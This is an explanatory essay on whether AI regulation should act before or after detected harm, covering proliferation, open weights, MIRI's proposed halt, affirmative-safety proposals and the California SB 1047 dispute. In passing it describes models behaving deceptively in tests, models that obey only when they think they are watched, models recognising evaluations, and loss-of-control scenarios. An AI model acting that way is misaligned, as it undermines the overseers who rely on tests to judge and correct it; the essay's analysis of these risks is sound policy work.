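# Precautionary and Reactive Regulation of AI: Does Waiting for Detected Harm Accept Proliferation?

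## What it means to regulate AI before or after harm

Much of the disagreement over government rules for building, releasing and using artificial intelligence (AI) is about when they should take effect. Precautionary regulation applies before anyone has shown harm, and often requires developers to demonstrate safety first. Reactive regulation begins once someone has detected harm or strong evidence of it.

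Supporters of the reactive approach consider it a proportionate response to a risk that nobody can yet measure. Critics reply that developers race one another and the technology spreads while a government waits for harm, and that choosing to wait therefore means accepting both. Others take a middle position and would regulate once tests show that a model can do something dangerous, whether or not it has hurt anyone.

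### Five moments at which a government could act

Take a hypothetical AI model that can break into computer networks. Evidence about it might reach a government in roughly this order:

| Moment | What the government knows | In the example |
|---|---|---|
| Forecast | Trends or arguments suggest that danger is coming | Researchers expect models to reach this level of skill within two years |
| Capability test | A model has done the dangerous thing under test conditions | Testers watch the model break into a copy of a hospital's network |
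| Near miss | An event outside the laboratory could have caused serious harm but did not | An intruder turns the model on a real hospital, and staff cut the connection in time |
| First harm | There is an identifiable victim | A hospital loses its records and cancels operations |
| Statistical harm | Damage shows up across a population, with a known cause | Insurers' figures tie rising losses to attacks that use the model |

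This order is typical but can vary. *Social Control of Technological Risks*, a law review article on environmental and safety regulation, describes nuclear accidents that fit the lower half of the table. The partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania in 1979 was a near miss, because it released so little radiation that the projected number of deaths is zero. Chernobyl, in 1986, caused both kinds of harm. About 35 people died soon afterwards from trauma and acute radiation, and the article gives a projection of some 4,000 early deaths from cancer among roughly five million people who received lower doses. Those later deaths are known only as a statistical estimate, since a doctor can hardly trace any one cancer to the reactor.

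Regulation is precautionary if it acts on evidence ranging from forecasts to capability tests, and reactive if it acts at or after the first harm. Near misses fall between the two. Civil aviation relies heavily on them; the industry tracks its minor failures meticulously, and experience with small failures improves knowledge of large ones. Waiting for statistical proof is the most reactive approach. In historical case studies that the OECD's *Understanding and Applying the Precautionary Principle in the Energy Transition* cites, the European Environment Agency found that by the time strong evidence of cause arrived, the harm had usually become more widespread than when people first noticed it. The agency also observed that fast-moving technologies change in the meantime, which lets their makers claim that the new version is safe.

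Every rule of this sort needs a trigger, a condition that puts it into effect. A harm trigger requires that damage has occurred, while a capability trigger requires only that tests show a model can do something dangerous. Much of the dispute over timing comes from mistaking a capability trigger for a harm trigger. The mistake is easy to make because someone who wants to wait for "evidence" may mean evidence of injury or laboratory evidence of a dangerous capability, and the two are some distance apart in the table.

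Objections to AI regulation are misdirected when they overlook what evidence triggers a rule. The Chamber of Progress, a technology industry group, complained that a California bill on advanced AI would push developers into "speculative fiction about imagined threats" (Druzin, Boute and Ramsden, 2025, *Confronting Catastrophic Risk*). That complaint has force against a rule based on forecasts, but much less against one that applies after testers have observed the behavior in question. The opposite complaint, that waiting for evidence lets the technology spread, is also weaker if the evidence comes from a test the developer runs before release.

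Kolt, Shur-Ofry and Cohen (2025), in *Lessons from complexity theory for AI governance*, suggest that governments may need to tighten safety standards on the basis of interim results from red-teaming, in which testers deliberately try to draw dangerous behaviour out of a model. This capability trigger would let regulators act without waiting for the final results or for studies of how probable the harm is. Kolt and his co-authors count this as precaution, though it relies on measurement. Companies use the same kind of trigger in if-then commitments, which are promises to have a given safeguard in place once a model has a given capability. Red-teaming shows what a model can do in a tester's hands, but provides little evidence of who would use it that way or how often they would succeed.

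### The precautionary principle and the burden of proof

The precautionary principle comes from environmental law, and lawyers have never agreed on one definition. Governments adopted its weak form in the Rio Declaration of 1992, under which "lack of full scientific certainty" is no reason to postpone cost-effective measures against potentially serious or irreversible damage. This removes only one excuse for delay. A government can still decline to act because the threat is small or the remedy too expensive.

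A group of 32 scholars, activists and treaty negotiators went further at a meeting in Wisconsin. Their statement, in the Science and Environmental Health Network's *Wingspread Conference on the Precautionary Principle* (1998), is the usual example of the strong form of the principle. It requires whoever proposes an activity that threatens harm to prove it safe, rather than requiring the public to prove it dangerous. Whoever bears this burden of proof must produce the evidence and loses if it is missing, so where the burden falls decides what happens while nobody knows whether the activity is safe.

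In the United States, a company must satisfy the Food and Drug Administration before it can sell a new drug. The rule for industrial chemicals was different when Sachs (2011) examined it in *Rescuing the Strong Precautionary Principle from Its Critics*. The Environmental Protection Agency had to prove "unreasonable risk" before it could restrict a substance. The statute required no routine risk assessment, and basic toxicity data did not exist for the vast majority of chemicals in cookware, toys and food packaging. Sachs argues that the rule caused this lack of data. Requiring firms to prove safety gives them a reason to do the research, but letting them sell until somebody else proves danger discourages it.

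In *Beyond the Precautionary Principle*, the legal scholar Cass Sunstein (2003) makes the best-known objection to the strong form of the precautionary principle. He calls this form "literally paralyzing" because doing nothing also carries risks. A regulator who withholds a drug spares patients its side effects but leaves them with the disease, so a principle that forbids creating any risk forbids both withholding the drug and approving it. Sunstein thinks people miss this because they consider only some of the risks and because they care more about losses than about gains they never had. He does not object to regulating under uncertainty, and accepts that even a low risk may justify it.

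Sachs answers that the strong form creates only a presumption, which a firm can overturn, for instance by showing that its product's benefits exceed the costs. He and Sunstein are partly arguing about different rules. The Wingspread wording covers any threat of harm, whereas Sachs limits the principle to serious threats and concedes that it should not govern every risk. Sunstein's objection seems to me decisive against a universal rule.

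It has less force against licensing for a named class of products, where legislators weighed the risks on both sides when they chose the class.

It is an open question whether AI belongs in such a class. Druzin and colleagues hold that the possibility of human extinction obliges states to regulate AI, and that the burden of proof should fall on developers, who know most about their own products. They acknowledge that a reversed burden does not yet have enough international support to count as law, and in 2010 the International Court of Justice declined to read one into a treaty. A reversed burden would also be difficult to apply in practice. A drug company tests a compound for a stated use at a stated dose, but a general-purpose AI model has neither, so it is harder to say what its developer would have to prove.

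### Proportionality

Both camps appeal to proportionality, the requirement that a measure fit the risk it addresses. The European Commission's *Communication from the Commission on the precautionary principle* (2000) defines it more precisely as matching measures to the level of protection a society has chosen. Measures should not aim at zero risk, and regulators should look for less restrictive alternatives. A total ban will sometimes be excessive and sometimes the only adequate response.

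On this definition, proportionality alone cannot determine when to regulate. Choosing the level of protection is a political decision, and a society that tolerates more risk can wait longer and still act proportionately. The Commission also requires decision-makers to count the costs of inaction, and it treats a decision to do nothing as a response. It notes that when a hazard's effects appear only after ten or twenty years, the risk can be reduced only at the time of exposure.

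The Commission's version of precaution applies only once somebody has identified a potentially dangerous effect and scientists have evaluated it as fully as they can but still cannot determine the risk. The measures remain open to review as the science develops, and they can be as light as a research programme or a public warning. European law requires prior approval only for some products, such as medicines and pesticides. For other products, the Commission would decide case by case whether to shift the burden of proof.

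### The Collingridge dilemma

Early regulation may rest on thin evidence, but the British scholar David Collingridge explained in 1980 why waiting for better evidence may not help. *If Innovation in AI Systematically Violates Fundamental Rights* (2025) quotes his observation that "when change is easy, the need for it cannot be foreseen". By the time the need is plain, change has become slow and expensive. People learn what a technology does by using it widely, and wide use creates companies, workers and customers with an interest in keeping it as it is. *An Instrument to Evaluate Governance Proposals* (2026) applies the dilemma to generative AI, where many risks became apparent only after companies had deployed it at scale.

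Genus and Stirling, in *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*, recall that Collingridge proposed ways to keep technology controllable, including keeping several technical options open and preferring decisions that people can later correct. For example, a system of many small units is easier to change later than one with a few very large units.

New technologies since 1980 have also proved easier to control than the dilemma suggests. *Social Control of Technological Risks* points out that new technologies often carry familiar risks. A new engine, for example, still burns fuel, and chemists know what comes out of the exhaust. Nuclear plants are harder to analyse but easier to control, because there are few of them and competent organisations run them. Americans put millions of dirty cars on the road and cleaned them up afterwards. The article counts such delayed control as a success only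 if nature can withstand the harm without sudden collapse or irreversible damage. It also lists diffuse and weakly defined technological capabilities among the hard cases, a description that fits AI closely.

### Spread, competition and the question they raise

The release of "reasoning" models shows how an AI capability spreads. In 2024 the American company OpenAI released its o series of these models, which work through a problem in steps before answering and do better with more computing power. Kolt and colleagues report that models of this type have exceeded the accuracy of people with doctorates on certain scientific tests. OpenAI kept its models on its own computers, where it could monitor how customers used them and change or withdraw them. Early in 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, a reasoning model that anyone could download.

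R1 is an open-weight model, which means its developer, DeepSeek, published the trained numerical parameters that determine how it behaves. Anyone with a copy of these weights can run the model on their own machines and retrain it, including to remove its safeguards. DeepSeek could take the files off its website, but it could not recall the copies. The o series models were then frontier models, among the most capable in existence. The time between their appearance and R1's was a diffusion lag, the time a capability takes to get from the frontier to wide availability. Proliferation is this spread of a capability to more developers, users and countries. It can also happen without open weights, when a rival rebuilds a capability and sells access to it, but open weights make it permanent. Collingridge's late-stage problem was that change is too expensive, but once weights have been downloaded,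 there may be nobody able to make the change at all.

Competition also pushes developers to give up caution for fear of falling behind, a pattern called race dynamics. Druzin and colleagues report that the arrival of two Chinese models, DeepSeek and Alibaba's Qwen2.5-Max, intensified the contest with American companies. If a developer leads its nearest rival by four months, two months of extra safety testing would halve its lead, and the rival would also lose ground by testing longer. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) warns that developers under such pressure might discover a risk and release the system anyway. Racing and proliferation often occur together, but a rule might slow one without affecting the other, since two companies can race while publishing nothing and a university can spread a capability without racing anyone.

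Let *D* be the diffusion lag, *T* the time from a capability's first appearance to the first sign that it is dangerous, and *R* the time from that sign to a safeguard or rule in force. If *T* + *R* is greater than *D*, the capability spreads before the safeguard or rule is in force. A harm trigger makes *R* longer if the first sign was a test or a near miss, because the government then waits for damage before it begins to respond. A capability trigger can make *T* very short if the test takes place before release.

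A government that chooses to wait does, in one sense, accept the spread that happens meanwhile, if it can foresee that spread and knows that nobody can reverse it. It may even welcome the spread for its benefits. But critics of reactive regulation usually make a stronger claim, that waiting gives up a chance to prevent proliferation. This is true only if the chance existed. If a rival abroad would have published the same capability in the same month whatever the government did, an earlier rule would have changed little about who ended up with it.

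## The argument that waiting accepts proliferation

*The Compendium*, a long online document for non-specialists by Leahy, Alfour and colleagues (2024), attacks the approach to dangerous models that leading AI companies were promoting, which it calls the "reactive framework". It argues that artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that can do every task a person can do on a computer, would soon grow beyond human control and could end in human extinction. It blames this danger on a race between a few companies, and judges policies largely by whether they would stop the race.

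### The attack on the "reactive framework"

Under this framework, developers keep building more capable models, test them for dangerous abilities, and promise to add safeguards or pause if a test finds one. Leahy and his co-authors object that this reverses the usual burden of proof. In most areas of law, they write, "we do not wait for harm to occur before implementing safeguards". This is too broad. The American chemicals rules that Sachs criticised required the regulator to prove danger, and many safety rules for ordinary products came only after years of injuries. Their claim does fit nuclear power and medicines, so their objection assumes that advanced AI belongs in the same category.

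*The Compendium* also argues that the framework relies on a warning shot, a visible incident short of catastrophe that might move governments to act. It predicts that when one occurs, people will dispute whether a model has really crossed the threshold. Its example was a disputed report that o1, OpenAI's first reasoning model, had behaved deceptively. A reader objected that the tests had measured o1's capabilities rather than its goals, and that the testers had induced the deception. The authors promised to check. Whether or not the example was fair, specialists read the same results in opposite ways, which is roughly what *The Compendium* predicts for more serious findings. The incidents of 2026 are better evidence of how governments react.

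In the discussion after publication, one of the authors asked what the full plan is. This author wrote that most of what would have to happen after "we detect the dangerous thing" seems to require intervention on the scale of *A Narrow Path*, a set of ambitious policy proposals that several of the authors support.

Suppose a company finds that its new model can guide an amateur through making a pathogen. The company can keep the model off the market. It can't stop a foreign laboratory or a rival that will reach the same point four months later, and it may be unable to stop another state from stealing the weights. A government could act against each of these threats, but if it starts drafting its powers on the day of the test, the response lag *R* will probably exceed four months. Early testing shortens *T*, the time to the first sign of danger, but doesn't shorten *R* unless somebody has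 already prepared the response. The same author, speaking personally, worried that governments were adopting the companies' framework by default, in which case nobody would have prepared a response.

A reader on LessWrong, the forum where the authors announced their document, thought the label "reactive" was wrong. Anthropic's responsible scaling policy, for instance, defines a level of danger and the tests for it before any model has reached that level, and requires safeguards once a model does. The reader is right. Such a policy is precautionary because it has a capability trigger, so the complaint about waiting for harm does not apply to it.

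Other parts of the criticism do apply. Leahy and colleagues point out that the companies' proposals contain no route to government enforcement and let each company amend its own rules. The LessWrong reader accepted that the lack of a route to enforcement was a defect but defended the freedom to amend, arguing that a company that learns what works should be able to say so before legislators copy its policy into law. The reader acknowledged that this defence assumes the company is reasonable. A company that has fallen behind a rival can use the same freedom to loosen its safeguards.

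### The argument, premise by premise

The charge is strongest against a harm trigger, and for that case it can run as follows:

1. Until harm sets off the trigger, developers go on building more capable models.
2. Meanwhile the capability spreads, investment grows, and people and firms come to depend on it.
3. The spread is difficult or impossible to reverse.
4. A policymaker who is deciding whether to wait can foresee all of this.
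5. So a policymaker who chooses to wait chooses the spread.

**Development continues.** A reactive rule doesn't restrict developers until harm is detected, so the first premise fails only if they stop for their own reasons. Competition makes that unlikely, even for developers who want to stop. Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026) describes a debate inside OpenAI over how far and how fast the race could safely go, in the same week that the company released GPT-6 Astra and advertised it as a "generational leap" toward AGI. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis et al., 2025) calls this a collective action problem, in which developers who fear catastrophe keep building because they expect others to build anyway. The premise therefore looks secure. The collective action problem also suggests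 that some developers would welcome a rule that bound their rivals too, which makes early regulation easier than critics of the industry tend to assume.

**The capability spreads, and people come to depend on it.** *The Compendium* describes the barrier to entry in AI as low and falling fast. The LessWrong reader replied that reaching the frontier costs more every year, and that the barrier falls only for a fixed level of capability. The second premise depends only on this narrower claim. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computation needed to train a model to a given level of capability falls by a factor of three each year. At that rate, many more developers will soon be able to afford a capability that only the richest companies can afford now.

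The same reader also objected that a capability may be riskiest when it first arrives and nobody has experience containing it. If so, critics who concentrate on proliferation are focusing on the wrong period, and a government should watch a few frontier developers closely before it tries to limit who gets the technology later.

The argument seems right for only some dangers. A model that escapes its developer's control is probably most dangerous the first time, when its developer has not seen such behaviour before. The risk of deliberate misuse, however, grows as more people gain access. The first developer is usually a company that monitors its customers, but later users may include somebody who wants to hurt people. Experience with early models helps with later ones only where a defence exists. Software firms can patch a flaw once they know about it, but Barnett and Scher (2025) argue in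 *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* that biological weapons are much easier to make than to defend against. They add that proliferation also worsens the danger of losing control, because every new developer at the frontier is another party that must agree to any pause.

Investment and dependence are separate from the spread of the capability. *Regulating AI* (Migineishvili, Thakur and colleagues, 2026) puts American private investment in AI at about $100 billion in 2024. Money on that scale gives investors a reason to resist a later rule, and so does wide use, as Collingridge warned. But a new capability does not automatically bring investment on that scale or wide use. If a developer keeps a model in the laboratory, few people outside will depend on it.

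**The spread is hard to reverse.** This holds without qualification only for published weights. Dependence is costly to undo, but governments have done it. The 1987 Montreal Protocol phased out ozone-depleting chemicals already in use worldwide. Barnett and Scher cite it as a precedent but note that the benefits of giving up AI progress would be less obvious to countries, since AI is likely to be extremely useful economically and militarily, and the computers that run dangerous systems also do harmless work.

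Even after copies of a model's weights have spread, a government that controlled large groups of chips could limit what people did with them at scale, because running the model still requires chips. This works only if the model needs a data centre rather than a laptop. A capability that a company sells from its own servers is easier still to withdraw.

The third premise therefore supports early rules on publishing weights more than it supports early rules on everything. A government could require proof of safety before a developer publishes the weights of a highly capable model, but wait for evidence of harm before restricting uses that the developer can switch off.

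**The policymaker can foresee proliferation.** Scher and colleagues say that AI researchers cannot reliably predict when a system will develop a dangerous capability, and they therefore argue for conservative limits set in advance. The same uncertainty partly excuses a government that waited, since nobody could have told it which model would turn out to be dangerous, or when. But to foresee proliferation, an official needs to know only that cheaper and more widely available models tend to catch up with what frontier models can do, and this has happened often enough to be common knowledge among people who follow AI.

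Many officials may not know that AI will proliferate while they wait for detected harm. Migineishvili and colleagues read all 18 reports that American state committees on AI had published and found that they consistently stressed benefits over risks and tended to discuss risks cursorily. A legislator who relies on such a report may never consider what will spread in the meantime. That would be careless, but it would not amount to accepting proliferation. The charge of acceptance holds against officials who knew what would spread or whose advisers told them.

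### Three senses of "accepts"

The conclusion that a government "chooses" or "accepts" the spread could mean that the government intends it, foresees and permits it, or makes it more likely. Critics often switch between these meanings, but the premises support some better than others.

To intend the spread is to want it, either for its own sake or as a means to something else. The premises do not support this reading. A regulator who waits for evidence of harm might be glad if the technology did not spread in the meantime. Some governments do want AI to spread, and the state committee reports lean that way. The evidence for this is what those governments write about the benefits of AI. The timing of their rules is not evidence for or against it.

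The premises support the claim that a government that waits foresees and permits the spread, if it had the power to prevent it. The United States has much of that power because several of the leading developers are based there. A country with no frontier developer and no chip industry has little, so it would be odd to say that its parliament permits what OpenAI or DeepSeek does.

Precautionary rules also permit proliferation in this sense. Migineishvili and colleagues report an argument by the legal scholar Margot Kaminski that even regulation that tries to anticipate harm treats the adoption of AI as inevitable and then manages the risks. A licensing system, for example, permits the spread of everything it licenses. Critics of waiting therefore have to make the narrower complaint that it permits the spread of capabilities nobody has checked. Defenders of waiting can reply that precaution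 accepts foreseeable losses too, since, as the philosopher Nick Bostrom points out, people would go on dying if nobody built the technology.

Let *p*₁ be the probability that a capability has spread by a given date if the government waits, and *p*₂ the probability if it regulates early. Waiting makes the spread more likely if *p*₁ is greater than *p*₂, but whether the government permits the spread depends on *p*₁ alone. If *p*₁ is 95% and *p*₂ is 90%, a government that waits knowingly permits something close to certain, yet waiting adds only five percentage points to the probability. If they are 30% and 2%, the government can honestly say that it did not expect the spread, although waiting added 28 points.

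The five premises describe what happens while a government waits, so they bear on *p*₁ but not on *p*₂. To show that waiting causes proliferation rather than just permitting it, a critic must also show that some available rule would have worked, and the evidence for this is mixed. Scher and colleagues, who favour stopping AI development, estimate that if the United States alone paused, the nearest Chinese company might catch up in around six months. If both countries paused without enforcement elsewhere, the next developer would probably catch up within a couple of years. If these estimates are right, an early American rule makes a large difference to whether a capability has spread by next summer but very little to whether it has spread in five years. A six-month delay could still be valuable if software companies used it to fix flaws that the model had found.

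A policy of waiting could also raise *p*₁ by itself. Developers who know that no rule will bind them until somebody gets hurt have a reason to release early and win customers before a rule takes effect. This effect is plausible but hard to separate from the commercial pressure they would feel anyway.

Critics can't show that waiting causes a lasting spread that a government could have prevented unless the rule they favor extends beyond one country, which may be why several of them have proposed such a rule.

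### Affirmative proof of safety

A more modest alternative to waiting puts the burden of proof on individual developers. *Affirmative safety* (2024) proposes that anyone who wants to develop or deploy a high-risk AI system should first have to show that their activities keep risks below a regulator's thresholds. Evidence that the developer has addressed some risks to some extent would not be enough.

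The paper takes nuclear power as its model. American reactor designers must show that they expect core damage less than once in 10,000 years. For AI, the paper offers illustrative thresholds of 1 in 100,000 for a widespread loss of control and for a global security risk from AI-enabled biological weapons, 1 in 10,000 for misinformation that threatens democratic institutions, and 1 in 1,000 for an unexpected economic shock. It doesn't give a time period for these figures. A regulator would have to supply one, because a risk of 1 in 100,000 per year is about ten times as large as the same risk per decade.

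A developer could offer several kinds of evidence. Behavioural evidence comes from what the model does when testers try to provoke it. Cognitive evidence comes from inside the model. In one proposed test, a developer would receive perhaps 100 models, an unknown number of which follow instructions only when they infer that someone is watching. All of them would give identical answers on the chosen inputs, so the developer would have to identify the deceptive ones from their internal workings alone. Developmental evidence concerns how the developer built the system, and ideally includes a mathematical proof that the system will stay within certain bounds. The regulator would also look at the organisation, including its information security and emergency plans.

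The paper concedes that much of this evidence did not yet exist. Testing models' behaviour was the most mature method, but models were highly vulnerable to adversarial attack, and some could already recognise when they were being tested. Research on models' internals had produced no finding that could meaningfully strengthen a case for safety. There were few formal guarantees for frontier systems.

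In practice the standard would have been much stricter than it sounds. Nuclear engineers can estimate the frequency of core damage because they know a great deal about how pumps and valves fail, but AI developers lack comparable knowledge of their systems. Scher and colleagues report that many experts put the chance of human extinction from future AI advances at around 10%, which is ten thousand times the illustrative threshold for loss of control. The threshold covers a single developer's activities and the experts' estimate covers the whole future of AI, but the gap is wide enough to suggest that no frontier developer could have met the standard in 2024. A regulator who applied the thresholds literally would have stopped frontier development until the science improved. Relaxing them to let developers pass would have meant returning to case-by-case judgments of incomplete evidence.

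Anthony Aguirre's *Keep the Future Human* (2025) proposes an international agency that would cap the computation anyone may use for AI. The agency would lower the cap if better algorithms made it too high, and raise it only when it judged this safe, for instance once provable guarantees of safety existed. Proof of safety would have to satisfy an agency acting for many countries, and no developer could earn an exemption by itself.

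### MIRI's proposed halt

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research nonprofit in Berkeley, California, would go further. Scher and colleagues on its Technical Governance Team propose an agreement under which the United States and China would lead a coalition to prevent the development of artificial superintelligence, AI substantially smarter than humans at all cognitive tasks. The ban would last until superintelligence could be built safely, which might take decades.

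The agreement would set limits on the total number of arithmetic operations a developer may use to train a model:

| Operations used in training | Rule |
|---|---|
| Below 10²² | No approval or monitoring |
| 10²² to 10²⁴ | Coalition must approve and monitor the training |
| Above 10²⁴ | Prohibited |

Training DeepSeek's R1 took about 4 × 10²⁴ operations, about four times the agreement's limit, so the agreement would have forbidden it. Existing models could stay in use. To enforce the limits, the coalition would locate existing AI chips, track new ones, and forbid anyone to keep more than the equivalent of 16 H100s outside a monitored facility. The H100 is a leading Nvidia chip, and 16 of them cost about $500,000 in 2025.

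Scher and colleagues would also restrict research into better algorithms, although they say such bans are normally a bad idea. They make an exception because the computation required for a given capability falls by a factor of three each year. If that continued, a training run that needs 10,000 chips today would need about 14 in six years, and a developer could do it without exceeding the limit on unmonitored chips. Progress can also come in jumps, as with the transformer, the design behind today's language models. By one estimate, it cut the computation required by a factor of about seven, roughly two years of progress at the usual rate. Scher and colleagues think inspectors could verify a research ban because only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the necessary skills.

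They answer the suggestion to wait and pause later with reasons close to the five premises. Since nobody can predict when a dangerous capability will appear, a late pause may come after someone has trained the dangerous model. Governments would then have to control the running of models as well as their training, which is more invasive. In the meantime, more chips reach more places, and states may build secret facilities. On this account, waiting also spreads the means of evading a later ban. This objection is more concrete than *The Compendium*'s and easier to check, because investigators can count chips.

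The authors concede that the agreement would have substantial drawbacks. The world would miss out on useful AI capabilities, and industry and financial markets would lose money. The United States would give up its technological lead, and inspections could leak sensitive information. The monitoring could also help an authoritarian government. They reply that the current path is worse in this respect, because a handful of people could end up controlling an aligned superintelligence, meaning one that does what its makers want. That reply is slightly at odds with their view that developers are not on track to align such a system at all. They also accept that the political will for the agreement did not exist, and that a covert project might defeat it.

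Whether these drawbacks are worth accepting depends mostly on how great the danger is. The authors argue that even a 10% chance of extinction would justify the agreement, and the figure rests on expert opinion. In a 2023 survey they cite, 38% of respondents from leading AI conferences gave at least a 10% chance of an extremely bad outcome if AI came to outperform humans at every task. Someone who puts the risk at one in a million can accept every premise about proliferation and still reject the halt, because those premises show that waiting has a downside but not how serious it is.

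### The off switch and its trigger

Barnett and Scher, who belong to the same team, ask for less in the short term. They want governments to build an "off switch", meaning the technical, legal and institutional means to shut down dangerous AI projects around the world. Building it would not commit anyone to using it. A first version might cover only the United States, and later versions could let governments stop one kind of activity without stopping the rest. This proposal is the closest the critics come to explaining what happens after detection. The inspectors, legal powers and lists of chips would already be in place, which would shorten *R*.

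Someone must still decide when to use an off switch, so the dispute over timing returns. Barnett and Scher list possible grounds for using it, including tests of what models can do, forecasts of what they will soon do, and agreed red lines. They want the decision to look ahead because they believe that acting too late could be fatal, but they acknowledge that false alarms would also have significant downsides and leave the right balance as a question for research. MIRI's April 2026 *Summary* of their work describes one route in which harm is the trigger, with countries agreeing to a short pause after an AI disaster serves as a warning shot. MIRI adds that governments might decide to act sooner, since nothing guarantees a warning before a catastrophe.

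Development continues until somebody uses the off switch, so until then the first two premises apply to MIRI's plan as they do to any other. Barnett and Scher ask how much proliferation would make an off switch unworkable. One test they suggest for withholding a model is whether the world could still carry out a shutdown after the developer published the weights. This test would let a government wait for evidence on most questions while blocking the releases that would leave it unable to act on that evidence. Nobody has yet worked out how to measure whether a shutdown would still be possible after a release.

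Preparation also does not settle who will decide. Chatham House, the London foreign-policy institute, recommends that states draft agreements for an AI crisis in advance but leave the contentious questions of enforcement, burden-sharing and limits on sovereignty until the agreements come up for approval and entry into force. This makes drafting easier, but if approval waited until the crisis, governments would have to settle those questions while the capability was already spreading.

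## The case for acting only on evidence of harm

Some defenders of reactive regulation agree with MIRI that governments should prepare their response in advance, but they would leave developers largely free until there is evidence of harm. A chartered engineer who blogs as prof serious argued in *Regulating What We Do Not Understand* (2026) that governments should be wary of writing rules for speculative harms and should build the technical skill to notice real harms and intervene quickly.

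The engineer is comfortable with regulation, including criminal penalties, and accepts that good engineering prevents failures for which there is a "credible technical basis". The engineer objects to rules based on conjecture about what AI will be able to do, how people will use it and what the consequences will be.

### How early rules can go wrong

The engineer worries less about lost innovation than about a well-publicized concern becoming a fixed constraint before anyone understands how large the harm is or how it comes about. Developers then build their systems around the constraint, and the design can outlast the rule. Collingridge feared that people would discover a technology's faults only after they had come to depend on it. prof serious has a similar fear about regulation, because a legislature can repeal a rule far more easily than engineers can undo the design choices that followed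 from it.

Early rules may also stop people from learning whether the rules were necessary. If a government restricts experiments because a risk is uncertain, the risk stays uncertain and the restriction stays in place. The strength of this argument depends on the rule. It applies fully to MIRI's proposed halt, which would forbid the training runs that could show what more capable models do. A requirement to test models before release has the opposite effect, because it produces data that developers might not otherwise collect. Sachs found that American regulators knew so little about chemicals because no early rule had required companies to investigate them.

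The engineer also suspects that early rules protect established companies, which are visible and organised, while the people who would gain from an immature technology are hard to identify. A $2 million safety assessment would barely affect a company that spends billions on training, but it might force a start-up with ten employees to close. Legislators can exempt small developers, but the exemption would also cover those whose models are dangerous. Once a government has passed a law, officials may feel falsely reassured and neglect less dramatic problems that are already hurting people.

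### An observatory for AI

Instead of early rules, prof serious proposes an observatory whose expert staff would examine how AI is used and detect harm as it emerges. They would have access to relevant data and receive reports of incidents and near misses, including from the public. They could report directly to authorities that can require changes to a system or restrict its use. Lawmakers could later use their findings to write better rules.

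In the earlier example of a model that can break into computer networks, a hospital cuts off an intruder in time. Under this proposal, the hospital would report the near miss the same day. The observatory's staff would use the developer's records to trace the attack to a commercial model, and an authority would order the developer to block that kind of use. This might take a week, whereas a government that had to pass a law first might take two years.

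This partly answers the charge that waiting accepts proliferation. The observatory's staff would be at work throughout, and the engineer wants evidence from tests and near misses to allow action before anyone suffers harm, whereas critics picture a government that does nothing until there is a victim. Close observation shortens *T*, the wait for a first sign of danger, and the direct route to the authorities shortens *R*, the response lag, so a safeguard is more likely to arrive before the capability has spread.

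The proposal is also less reactive than it sounds, because an authority that acts on a test result is using a capability trigger and so regulates before harm occurs. The engineer still differs from the advocates of licensing on the burden of proof. With an observatory, a developer may release a model unless somebody has found evidence of danger. If nobody has evidence either way, the model spreads, and to that extent the proposal still accepts proliferation.

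The proposed observatory itself depends on some mild precautionary regulation. Private companies hold much of the data and might share it voluntarily only until it embarrassed them. A government would probably have to require them to share it, and that requirement would bind developers before anyone had shown harm. The authorities receiving the data would also need their powers in advance.

The assumption that somebody can obey the order is harder to defend. If the intruder had used an open-weight model on a private computer, no developer would have records to search, and nobody could block the use. The observatory could still warn other hospitals and help them repair the weakness. The essay does not discuss open-weight models, which are the hardest case for its approach.

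Observation also works best when harm starts small. A faulty loan-approval system will wrong a few hundred applicants first, and good monitoring can catch it before it wrongs a million. But a model that helped somebody release a pathogen might cause no smaller harm first. The engineer answers that tests and near misses would supply the warning, so the whole scheme depends on how good the tests are.

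### The dispute over evidence for SB 1047

In 2024 California's politicians argued over much the same question. Senate Bill 1047 covered models that cost more than $100 million to train. Developers would have had to test these models for the ability to cause catastrophic harm and, if they found it, take reasonable steps to reduce the danger. The bill did not require a licence. *Letter to CA state leadership from Professors Bengio, Hinton, Lessig, & Russell* (2024) called it the "bare minimum" for effective regulation.

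Representative Zoe Lofgren, the senior Democrat on the science committee of the US House of Representatives, urged the state to put the bill aside for further study. In a letter published by the House Science Committee Democrats (2024), she wrote that the science of AI safety was in its infancy and that no standardised tests could establish with confidence whether a model might cause a "critical harm". She added that the bill relied on official guidance that did not yet exist. She saw little scientific evidence that advanced models could lead to mass casualties but ample evidence of discrimination and misinformation, and she supported rules against "demonstrable risks".

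State senator Scott Wiener, who wrote the bill, replied four days later in *Response to Your Letter Regarding California Senate Bill 1047* (Wiener, 2024). He said that the bill was about pathogens and attacks on power grids and banks, and that the risks were well documented. OpenAI and Anthropic had both named chemical, biological and nuclear weapons as potential threats from their models. An expert who had tested one model intensively said that such tools had gone from useless to quite good within a year. Wiener added that a legislature that waits for completely clear standards will never legislate.

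Wiener offered test results and forecasts rather than evidence of harm, while Lofgren was looking for something closer to injuries, so each could sincerely believe that the other had ignored the facts. Her complaint that the tests were immature also weakened her complaint that evidence for mass casualties was lacking. If the tests were too immature to show that a model was dangerous, they were also too immature to show that it was safe. Their immaturity is still a good objection to making developers liable based on the results, but a weaker objection to requiring developers to run tests at all.

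Lofgren also worried about open-weight models, which small companies build on because large companies give them away. She expected large companies to stop releasing them if the law held them responsible for what strangers did with the weights. She cited a July 2024 report by the National Telecommunications and Information Administration, a federal agency, which advised the government to monitor open weights but not restrict them for the time being. Monitoring can help a government decide whether to allow the next release, but it cannot help with a model that people have already downloaded.

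She also objected that developers would have to build in a "kill switch", and that no entrepreneur would build a product on a model that its developer could turn off. Wiener replied that the bill required a means of shutdown only while the model was in the developer's possession. This addressed the concern of entrepreneurs who used open weights, but it also meant that the duty ended when shutdown became impossible.

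The bill passed, and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in September. In *SB 1047 Veto Message*, Newsom (2024) objected that the bill selected models by cost and size. He argued that smaller, specialised models might prove as dangerous or more so, and that the bill might give the public a "false sense of security". He also objected that it would impose strict standards on even the most basic uses of a large model. He wanted rules that took account of where people use AI and what decisions it affects, informed by an "empirical trajectory analysis" of its capabilities.

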